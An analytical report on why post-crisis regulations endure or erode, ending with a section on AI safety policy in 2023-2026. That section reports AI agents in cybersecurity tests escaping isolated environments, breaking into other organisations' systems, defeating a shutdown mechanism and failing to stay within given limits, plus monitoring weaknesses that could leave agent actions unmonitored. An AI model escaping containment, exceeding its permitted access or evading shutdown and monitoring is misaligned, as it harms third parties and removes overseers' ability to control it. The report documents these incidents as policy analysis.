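The broadest comparison is a 2017 volume from Duke University that covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) caution against assuming that crises always bring regulation. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and mass shootings in the United States may have led to no significant change, while Congress created the Acid Rain Program of 1990 without a crisis. Because they wanted to explain how regulation changes after a crisis, they chose cases where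 it did change. Those cases can't show how often crises lead to rules, and they were not chosen to measure how long the rules last.

The histories in this account support both views. Governments tightened the double-hull rules for oil tankers after two later spills, as Romano would expect. The chemical accident rule lost most of its requirements within three years, as Coffee would expect, but it then came back without a new disaster on the scale of the one in West, Texas, which his theory does not explain. Olson's argument about organised groups should apply to oil companies and coastal residents just as it does to banks and depositors. Romano's method would be harder to apply to oil and gas, one of the industries in which Trebbi found that word counts are unreliable. Trebbi's comparison stops in 2014, two years before the well control rule.

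## Why do some reforms last?

Coffee and Romano both explain what happens to a rule by looking at the lobbyists and legislators who act on it. Political scientists who study policy feedback add that a policy also changes who will later defend or attack it, because people spend money, learn skills and form organisations in response to it. If they are right, how long a rule lasts depends on its design as well as on how angry the public was when it passed.

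### How a policy changes its own politics

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." Pierson (1993) gave the standard account of how this happens in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of four books on government and economic history. He found that policies do this in two main ways, by giving people resources and incentives and by shaping how people understand their own interests.

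A reform can last because it leads the people who benefit to organise in its support. After Congress made pensions for American Civil War veterans more generous, veterans organised to demand still more. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, grew in a similar way. It sold health insurance to older people before Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly, existed, and afterwards it sold policies to cover what Medicare left out. The insurance gave people a reason to join, and the members gave AARP political influence. A reform can also last because it changes how people think about a benefit, though this is harder to observe. For instance, a worker whose pay slip shows a pension contribution may come to see the pension as already earned.

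Pierson also borrowed the idea of lock-in from economists who study technology. A typewriter keyboard can stay standard after better ones appear because people have learned to use it and expect others to use it too. The economist Brian Arthur listed four conditions that make this likely: high set-up costs, skills that improve with use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that the standard will last. A rule can meet these conditions too. Automatic train control comes close to meeting them, because railroads run over one another's tracks and a company that dropped the system would have trouble using its neighbours' lines.

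Pierson's best example of lock-in is public pensions. In the United States, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Moving to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents' pensions and once for its own, so President Reagan could not seriously attempt it. Britain's earnings-related pension was too new to have created this problem on the same scale, and Margaret Thatcher shifted much of it to private provision.

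Pierson wrote that convincing illustrations of these effects were easy to find, but that nobody knew how common the effects were or when to expect them. That caution still applies, since most of the cases below are also illustrations.

### A reform that lasted and one that came undone

In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik applied these ideas to what happens after a law passes. He studied reforms meant to benefit the general public, which Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes as the hardest kind to achieve because powerful groups often oppose them and few support them. He argues that the struggle continues after enactment, and that the reforms that last break up the old circle of officials, legislators and companies that ran the policy and give new people a stake in the result.

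He considers airline deregulation a durable reform. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Most of the large airlines wanted to keep these controls. The Airline Deregulation Act phased them out and then closed the board at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers change planes. New carriers entered the market, and several old ones went bankrupt.

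Ten years after the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, average fares were lower and more people were flying, although delays had become a common complaint. Restoring the old system would have required persuading Congress to create a new agency, taking routes away from airlines that had built hubs around them, and probably raising fares. The companies that had benefited from regulation had adapted or disappeared, so nobody with much influence had a reason to restore it.

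Congress repealed most of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 within a year and a half. The act limited what older people paid for long hospital stays and large doctors' bills, and would have added prescription drug coverage. Older people had to fund these benefits themselves, partly through an income-based surcharge of up to $800 a person in 1989. The surcharge fell on the better-off, many of whom already had similar insurance from a former employer.

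The surcharge also came before most of the drug benefit. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, a short summary of Patashnik's argument, this order helped turn older people against the law. AARP had supported the law, but many of its members rebelled. In August 1989 a crowd of pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for the tax. Congress repealed nearly all of the Medicare provisions that November.

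The two laws differed in how easily people could see the benefits. Millions of travellers paid lower fares from the early 1980s on, whereas pensioners received a tax bill before any benefits. Safety rules passed after a disaster resemble the Medicare law, because the costs come first. A company pays for equipment now, and the people this protects from an accident never know they would have been hurt. Safety rules therefore attract defenders less easily than pensions or cheap flights do. However, Patashnik's reforms were not responses to disasters, and in most of the cases in this report the costs fall on companies, which are fewer than pensioners but better organised.

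### Policies that make enemies

Pierson noticed that a policy can also strengthen its opponents. The American regulatory laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which made executives in different businesses aware of their shared interests. They founded or revived lobbies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that scholars had concentrated too much on policies that build support, and that the opposite is probably very common. They later described three ways in which it can happen, each of which has a parallel in the histories above:

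- An organised group suffers losses that nobody expected. Companies discovered what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's audits of internal controls would cost only after it was law.
- Politicians exploit the fact that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The Medicare surcharge is the obvious example.
- Alternatives appear that were not available before. Companies in the Arctic can now propose a seabed device in place of a second drilling rig.

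Jacobs and Weaver also question whether supporters always keep a policy stable and opponents always change it. A programme with satisfied beneficiaries may keep growing, as veterans' pensions did, and one with many opponents may survive because they can't agree on a replacement.

Galvin and Thurston, however, argue that policies do not often generate their own political support, and that reformers wrongly expect it because of Medicare, the usual example of success. Patashnik and Zelizer gave a similar warning in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* about two major laws from President Obama's first term, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, while both were still being fought over.

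Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank Act within four months of each other in 2010, with the same majorities and almost no Republican votes. By 2017 about 20 million people had gained health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and several Republicans whose states had accepted federal money to cover poorer residents were reluctant to take that coverage away. Their reluctance probably explains some of the division that Ragusa and Birkhead blamed for the failure of repeal. Congress did remove parts of the law that imposed costs, including the penalty for going without insurance and a tax on expensive workplace plans that had never taken effect.

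Fewer people could tell that they had benefited from Dodd-Frank. The consumer bureau it created is the best test, because it obtained refunds and other relief worth roughly $20 billion for identifiable people. Those people did not form an organisation to defend the bureau, and Congress nearly halved its funding limit in 2025. A single refund seems to create much less loyalty than a benefit people would miss every month.

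### Money already spent

Feedback theory is too general to test as a whole, so it helps to test its mechanisms one at a time. The most promising one for regulation is sunk investment, the money companies have already spent on complying. Romano, like Davis Noll and Revesz, expects this spending to make repeal harder.

Power companies provided a clear example in July 2018. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, joined other industry groups and labor unions in a letter asking EPA to leave its 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions in place. They wrote that the industry had already spent more than $18 billion to comply. Parts of the same industry had earlier fought the rule all the way to the Supreme Court. In 2020 EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits themselves. Westmoreland, a coal mining company, then sued to have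 them struck down. It had bought no emission controls and was losing customers to cleaner fuels, so it still had something to gain. (The mercury rule was not a response to a disaster, but the companies' reasoning would be the same if it had been.)

The table compares eight requirements from earlier sections. The second column shows whether companies had paid most of the cost of complying when legislators or officials first weakened the requirement. For the reactor equipment, it shows whether they had done so by the 2019 vote. The third column shows whether members of both parties voted for the requirement in large numbers.

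| Requirement | Companies had paid? | Broad vote from both parties? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps push-out | No | No | Mostly repealed |
| Electronic train brakes | No | No vote in Congress | Repealed |
| Chemical accident rule | No | No vote in Congress | Mostly rescinded, then largely restored |
| Automatic train control | In part | Yes | Delayed, then completed |
| Offshore well control | In part | No vote in Congress | About a fifth rewritten |
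| Audits of internal controls | Yes | Yes | Smaller companies exempted |
| Stricter standards for banks of $50 billion to $250 billion | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Emergency equipment at US reactors | Yes | No vote in Congress | Kept |

Governments almost entirely removed the three requirements that companies had not yet paid for, but none of the other five disappeared. The sunk-investment argument predicts this pattern, which suggests that a rule is most at risk of removal between its adoption and its first deadline.

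There are two reasons for doubt besides the small number of cases. Opponents may attack the rules they hate most before anyone has to comply, so early repeal may reflect how unpopular a rule was. An attack can cause low investment as well as result from it, as it probably did with the chemical rule.

The audits and the bank standards were narrowed despite the money already spent on them. Both cost money every year, whereas a reactor owner who has bought pumps and generators mostly has to store and test them. Past spending should therefore protect requirements for equipment better than requirements for reports, inspections, capital or staff time. The well control rule closely fits this pattern, because the requirement for a second shear ram survived but the yearly report on the preventer's condition did not.

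### New defenders

Some rules give people a lasting reason to defend them. The families of the Colgan Air victims have lobbied for years for the 1,500-hour requirement for pilots. It is also defended by the pilots' unions, whose members gain bargaining power when fewer people qualify. This support may matter more to the requirement's survival than the evidence that it prevents crashes.

In finance, the advocacy group Better Markets was founded after 2008 to argue for strict rules. It is still active and has sued over the 2026 capital proposals. *After Dodd-Frank*, a study of how regulators carried out the Act, found that they took many actions against the industry's strongly expressed wishes, at significant cost to the companies. This counts against the view that banks simply captured the process once the public stopped watching. But the study covers the years when the rules were first written,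 and the main retreat came later.

Auditors are an exception. Accounting firms were well organised and earned large fees from audits of internal controls, yet they could not stop Congress from exempting smaller companies. Perhaps the firms had less to lose from the exemption than those companies had to gain.

Coffee proposes that when Congress passes a crisis law, the law should set up a permanent panel of experts to defend it, funded by a levy on the industry. The president would appoint the first members, who would then choose their own successors, so that later presidents could not fill the panel with opponents of the law. Regulators would have to submit rule changes to the panel for public comment, and it might be able to delay them for up to a year.

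The idea follows from the theory, because it replaces a scattered public with a small, well-funded group. But Coffee's two examples of suitable members were Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, and Barney Frank. By then Frank had been a director of Signature Bank for three years and favoured raising the $50 billion threshold. Coffee does say that members would need conflict-of-interest rules, but Frank's career shows that the people who wrote a law won't necessarily keep defending its original terms.

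### Independence, legal form and wide majorities

An independent regulator should be harder to weaken than one that takes orders from ministers. Japan's nuclear regulator and Britain's Health and Safety Executive support this, since both took over safety from departments that promoted the industry, and both are still responsible for it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began with funding from the Federal Reserve and a director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020, and Congress reduced the funding in 2025.

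The Fed has its own income and more independence than almost any other American agency, yet it put most regional banks under lighter rules in 2019 and proposed lower capital requirements in 2026. Presidents appointed governors who wanted less demanding rules, and those governors used the Fed's independence to write them, so nobody had to cut its budget or abolish it. Independence protects a regulator from orders and budget cuts, but its new leaders can still weaken its rules.

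Legal form matters in a similar, limited way. Among the seventeen requirements, statutes weakened more slowly than agency rules, although the difference depended heavily on the double-hull requirement. Legal form determines how many people must agree to a change, but it has little bearing on whether anyone wants one. A secretary's order split the offshore regulator, and the split lasted fifteen years because the industry didn't much mind it. A 2010 statute requires a rule on bankers' bonuses, but regulators have never written it.

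Support from both parties should also help a reform last, since a party is less likely to attack a law that its own members voted for. No member of Congress voted against the final version of the Oil Pollution Act, and Congress has kept to its schedule for requiring double hulls. But only three members of the House and no senators voted against Sarbanes-Oxley, and Congress still cut back its audit requirement. The Medicare law of 1988 passed by 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate, and Congress repealed most of it less than eighteen months later.

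A large majority straight after a scandal may show that members were afraid to vote no. Such a majority probably protects a law less than agreement between the parties about what the law should do. Of the mechanisms here, sunk investment fits the cases best and a wide majority fits them worst.

### Why Europe moved more slowly

Coffee noted in 2018 that the European Union had kept most of its post-crisis financial rules while the United States was loosening its own. He thought the difference came from how power is divided. In the United States, one party can control both Congress and the presidency, so a single election can bring reform or reverse it. No single election can do that in the European Union, where lobbyists who win over the French or German government still have to persuade the other governments. This division of power also made Europe slower to adopt reforms.

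Coffee also offered two less comforting explanations. European politicians might have been too busy with Britain's departure from the EU to think about deregulation, or the retreat might not have started yet.

Britain's departure from the EU was a fair test of his main argument. From 2014 an EU law limited a banker's bonus to one year's salary, or two if shareholders agreed. Britain had opposed the limit and challenged it in court without success. It could not remove the limit by itself while it was a member state, but it did so in October 2023, less than three years after EU law stopped applying there. The EU still has the limit. British regulators argued that it had led banks to raise fixed salaries, which are harder to reduce in a bad year, so the change may have been a correction. But Britain's reasons had hardly changed since 2014, whereas it no longer needed other governments to agree.

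The retreat that Coffee warned about has begun in the EU, though slowly. The European Commission twice postponed the part of Basel III that covers banks' trading risks, until January 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared a disadvantage. In June 2025 the Commission also proposed easier rules for securitisation, the bundling of loans into bonds that was central to the 2008 crisis. It argued that the rules written after the crisis were too cautious and had kept the European market small.

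Coffee's comparison therefore still holds for speed, since the EU had mostly delayed rules and proposed changes while the United States had already put looser ones into force. It explains less well what protects European rules. He wrote that Brussels had no common political agenda, but since 2024 the Commission has made cutting the burden of regulation one of its main priorities. Divided government also doesn't protect Europe from competition with a country that has loosened its rules first. His forecast that Europe would become more active against money laundering was more accurate, as a new EU authority for that purpose opened in Frankfurt in 2025.

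### The argument over sunset clauses

If feedback makes rules hard to change, it protects bad rules as well as good ones. Romano starts from this worry in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. She expects crisis laws to contain poorly suited provisions, which are often old proposals, and Congress takes years to fix even acknowledged mistakes. It took eleven years, for example, to make fairly small revisions to a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials.

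She proposes routinely putting a sunset clause in crisis laws, so that Congress has to review them once it knows more. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out changes on a small scale. The offshore safety bureau's waivers, which it reviewed before revising the well control rule, were roughly this kind of experiment.

Critics of sunset clauses object that they shift the burden of winning a vote from a law's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of an ordinary statute have to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president. When a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to get a renewal through the same steps, and opponents only need to delay it until the law expires. Under Coffee's theory, the timing also helps opponents, because the law expires years after the crisis, when the public has lost interest but the industry still cares.

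Romano's own account of Congress also counts against her proposal, because the obstacles she thinks protect crisis laws from repeal would hinder their renewal too.

Even if each renewal is likely to succeed, the risk that a law will lapse becomes substantial over decades. Suppose a law must be renewed every five years and each renewal has a 10 percent chance of failing, a figure chosen only for illustration. After five renewals, about 59 percent of such laws (0.9^5) would still exist, a loss of about 2 percent a year. The list of major repeals suggests a rate of less than 1 percent a year for ordinary statutes.

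### Two laws after September 11

Congress has tried sunset clauses on two programmes that it created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with opposite results.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers tens of billions of dollars, and many stopped covering terrorism. Developers then had difficulty borrowing money for large buildings. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer the cover and promised that the government would share their losses from a major attack. Congress set up the programme for three years, then renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It now runs until the end of 2027, and the government has never paid a claim under it.

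The renewals did some of what Romano hopes for. As private insurers recovered, Congress used the renewals to reduce the risk taxpayers carried. It cut the government's share of losses above each insurer's deductible from 90 to 80 percent and raised the insured losses needed to trigger payment from $5 million to $200 million.

The chemical facility programme began in October 2006, when Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. High-risk plants had to assess their weaknesses, write a security plan and accept inspections. The department also checked the names of people with access to dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress authorised the programme for three years and then extended it repeatedly, often for short periods.

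By July 2023 the federal chemical security programme covered about 3,200 sites. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. In the Senate, a bill can pass quickly only if nobody objects, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected because he wanted Congress to examine whether federal programmes duplicated one another. The Senate left for its summer break without a vote, and the programme's authority ended on July 28. Officials could no longer require a security plan, inspect a plant without its consent or run the watchlist checks. By the end of 2025, all bills and lobbying campaigns to revive the programme had failed.

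The American Chemistry Council and other trade groups urged Congress to restore the programme, partly because their members had already invested in meeting it, but Congress did not. In the earlier case in this section, companies succeeded in defending a rule that they had paid to meet.

The insurance programme also faced opposition from a single senator, so opposition doesn't explain the difference. Tom Coburn of Oklahoma blocked its renewal in December 2014, and it lapsed at the end of the year. Congress restored it within two weeks, by 416 to 5 in the House and 93 to 4 in the Senate. Insurers, property developers and banks stood to lose money if the gap continued, because loan agreements often require terrorism cover. When the chemical programme lapsed, companies would have liked it back but could manage without it, because they kept their fences and cameras and faced fewer inspections.

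The people who lost protection were those living near the plants, and few of them are likely to have known that the programme existed. The programme had also covered ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded in West, Texas, and that EPA's accident rule leaves out. (The West plant should have reported its stock to the department and never did.)

A sunset clause seems reasonably safe for a law whose beneficiaries would lose money as soon as it expired. Most safety rules are more like the chemical programme. For those, requiring Congress to review the rule by a set date might serve Romano's aim better, with the rule staying in force until Congress votes to change it. She would object that Congress could ignore the review. That is a drawback, since a poor rule might then last for years, but the chemical programme's expiry date didn't produce a proper review either.

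## How long has caution about AI lasted so far?

Governments and companies have had formal safety measures for advanced AI for only about three years, and they have already dropped or postponed several. A 2023 US executive order lasted less than fifteen months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and withdrew the promise in 2026. Colorado replaced its AI law before any of the law's requirements took effect.

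None of these measures followed an accident, so they can't show how long caution lasts once people have seen danger. Other measures did follow one, but they are at most five months old. They date from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

Several kinds of event can look like caution wearing off, but not all of them are signs of it. A company that pauses training to fix its security intends to resume, so the end of the pause is a loss of caution only if the fixes were poor. Withdrawing a promise is a loss of caution unless the company keeps to it anyway. A postponed law may still take full effect, as the one requiring automatic train control did five years late, or the legislature may use the extra time to cut it back.

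### The American order and the European delay

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it with Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A change of president had also undone the American agency rules in the earlier table, but Trump could revoke the order without public comments or evidence. The Commerce Department's institute for testing AI models, announced two days after Biden's order, continued under a new name after the order was revoked.

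The European Union's AI Act is harder to change, because the member governments and the European Parliament both have to agree, but they amended it just under two years after it entered into force in August 2024. Article 113 had set August 2, 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amending law took effect six days earlier, on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a National Law Review briefing. The new deadline is December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of sixteen months, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, a delay of one year.

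Supporters of the delay had a fair argument, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Railroads had made a similar argument in 2015. The amending law also made parts of the Act stricter, adding bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material that apply from December 2026.

The EU also kept the part of the Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules address severe AI risks more directly than the postponed ones do. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use it.

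### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It dealt with discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis raised doubts about it very soon afterwards, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. The law's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. In 2025 legislators tried to amend them, could not agree, and postponed them to June 30, 2026.

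According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Trump had told the US attorney general in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that the White House considered too burdensome. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general that paused enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement bill four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14.

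Under Colorado's replacement law, which starts on January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it, and in some circumstances must let the person correct the data and ask for a human review. According to the law firm briefing *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026), the new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessment, and the duty to report problems to the attorney general within 90 days.

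Lawyers and trade publications disagree about whether Colorado retreated. PYMNTS ran the headline *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), and The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes a "more targeted compliance model". Jones Walker calls Colorado the clearest case study in "global AI regulatory retrenchment". Jones Walker's reading fits the facts better. Companies no longer have to look for discrimination before it happens, and legislators couldn't have learned from experience that those duties were useless, because the old law never took effect. They did have advice from a working group that the governor had convened, and much of the replacement follows it.

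Companies that prepared early for the 2024 law lost some of their investment. Under that law, they could have earned a legal defence by following a recognised risk framework and testing their systems, but the new law gives no credit for this. Other companies may conclude that it is better to wait before preparing, as companies did when EPA suspended the chemical rule.

Enforcement of the narrower law may also start late. The attorney general can't bring cases until the court rules on a motion from xAI, and xAI doesn't have to file it until he finishes writing the detailed rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups were pressing him in October to revise those rules and allow more time. If the ruling takes most of 2027, the law will be in force but unenforced during that time.

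### New York, California and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is aimed at catastrophes and covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

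Some of the amendments loosened the Act. The strictest duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the original threshold was $100 million in computing spending. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The original text required a yearly outside audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but recent summaries of the Act no longer mention one.

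Other amendments made the Act stricter. It now defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100, or over $1 billion in damage. The amendments also created a state office to oversee developers. Hochul presented the amended Act as a common standard with California in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

Hochul signed changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act fourteen weeks after she signed the Act itself, but she and the legislators had agreed on them before the first signing. The changes were therefore part of the bargaining that produced the Act, and it makes more sense to measure how long the Act has lasted from March 2026. Since then New York has been adding to its enforcement. In November it opened a registration portal for large developers, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit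 for AI cases, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* listed the same duties in November, so SB 53 seems to have gone through its first year without being weakened. Illinois has adopted similar requirements in SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 and adds the outside audits that New York dropped.

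The three states' laws have become more similar, which may help them last, because a company that has built a reporting system for California has less to gain from defeating New York's version. The federal government is the main threat to these laws. The Justice Department has already intervened against Colorado, and Congress could override all three with a single statute.

### Promises that companies rewrote

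Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models by how dangerous they might be and committed the company to pause training if it did not yet have the safeguards for the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

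The case for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have raised it in 2023, when it made the pledge. Since then, competition had grown and the models had come closer to the level at which the pledge might require the company to stop. The pledge lasted two years and five months, and no incident prompted Anthropic to withdraw it.

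OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had treated persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision still required strong safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger, and OpenAI had to apply that rule sixteen months later.

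### The pauses after July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that anyone can download. In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged the incident on July 21.

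On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter limits. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on August 18, when the company's largest planned run was still on hold. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, which was 39 days after the July 20 shutdown, so the hold lasted at most that long.

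On August 7 OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and restricted work on it as its framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Fortune reported that OpenAI did not regard its new safeguards as a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. But OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the incident. The simplest reading is that the break-in caused the July shutdown and the two-week pause, while a written commitment from 2025 caused the August restrictions on Astra.

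OpenAI also published figures showing that the August restrictions mostly moved computing from Astra-class models to others. In the week after August 7, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but work on other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up about 85 percent of the loss. Those numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The July shutdown, which covered every model that used the service, had cut the total sharply.

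Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this five months after giving up its pledge to pause, so dropping the pledge did not stop it from acting after an incident. But the pause was narrower than the one it had pledged, and Anthropic alone decided when to end it.

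OpenAI's repairs lasted about three weeks after the largest run restarted. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a training system can look up, and that the mechanism for shutting it down failed. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The security upgrades made since July had been insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

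OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed frontier training on October 1 and announced this on October 23. Before resuming, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut frontier training off from the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying afterwards that it had found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which doesn't rule out harder routes.

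METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on October 22 that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

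### What stayed after training resumed

The requirements that remain after a pause are better evidence of caution than the length of the pause. In August OpenAI limited internet access for its riskier workloads. By November, after the second escape, it was training its frontier models without live internet access. It also expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring across most uses of frontier models, inside and outside the company, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. So far OpenAI's rules have become stricter after each incident, as the double-hull rules did after later oil spills.

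The monitoring is also the requirement most likely to come under pressure. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing being monitored, and that burden recurs every day, like a bank's capital requirement.

OpenAI also held back a finished product. On September 28, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. In mid-November, OpenAI still cited the model as one it had held back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, although the July and September escapes had probably made it less willing to take the risk.

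OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still become stricter or looser. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, and OpenAI said the new approach would extend beyond the old one. Anthropic also completely rewrote its policy in February, and removed the pause.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the start and the first important change for each measure.

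| Measure | Start | Change | Result | After an incident? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawn or moved** | | | | | |
| US executive order | Oct 2023 | Jan 2025 | Revoked | No | Orders 14110 and 14148 |
| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion | Dec 2023 | Apr 2025 | Moved to other policies | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Sep 2023 | Feb 2026 | Withdrawn | No | Semafor |
| **Postponed or amended laws** | | | | | |
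| EU duties for high-risk systems | Aug 2024 | Jul 2026 | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | No | National Law Review |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | Aug 2025 | Postponed, then replaced in May 2026 | No | Mondaq |
| New York's RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Amended as agreed, starts Jan 2027 | No | Mondaq |
| **Temporary pauses** | | | | | |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Jul or Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | Ended after two weeks | Yes | OpenAI |
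| Hold on OpenAI's largest run | Summer 2026 | Aug 28, 2026 | Ended | Yes, and after the Astra finding | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training pause | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 | Ended after several weeks | Yes | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Sep 20, 2026 | Oct 1, 2026 | Ended after 11 days | Yes | The Tribune |
| **Still in place** | | | | | |
| California's SB 53 | Sep 2025 | None | In force since Jan 2026 | No | The Paypers |
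| No internet in OpenAI's frontier training | Oct 2026 | None | In place in Nov 2026 | Yes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Sep 2026 | None | OpenAI still citing it in Nov 2026 | After internal tests | OpenAI |

No incident had prompted any of the measures that governments or companies withdrew, postponed or cut. The measures that followed an incident were either meant to be short-lived or are too new to have been tested.

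The government measures give a rough hazard rate. Counting New York's law from March 2026, the executive order, the European duties and the laws of Colorado, New York and California were at risk for a combined 1.2 + 2.0 + 1.3 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 6.4 years. Three were weakened, a rate of 47 percent a year, compared with 4.6 percent for the statutes and 8.1 percent for the agency rules in the earlier table. The lower end of a standard 95 percent interval is about 10 percent, and the list leans towards measures that made news because they were cut. Two of the three changes came before anyone had to comply, as did the end of the electronic brakes requirement and the swaps provision.

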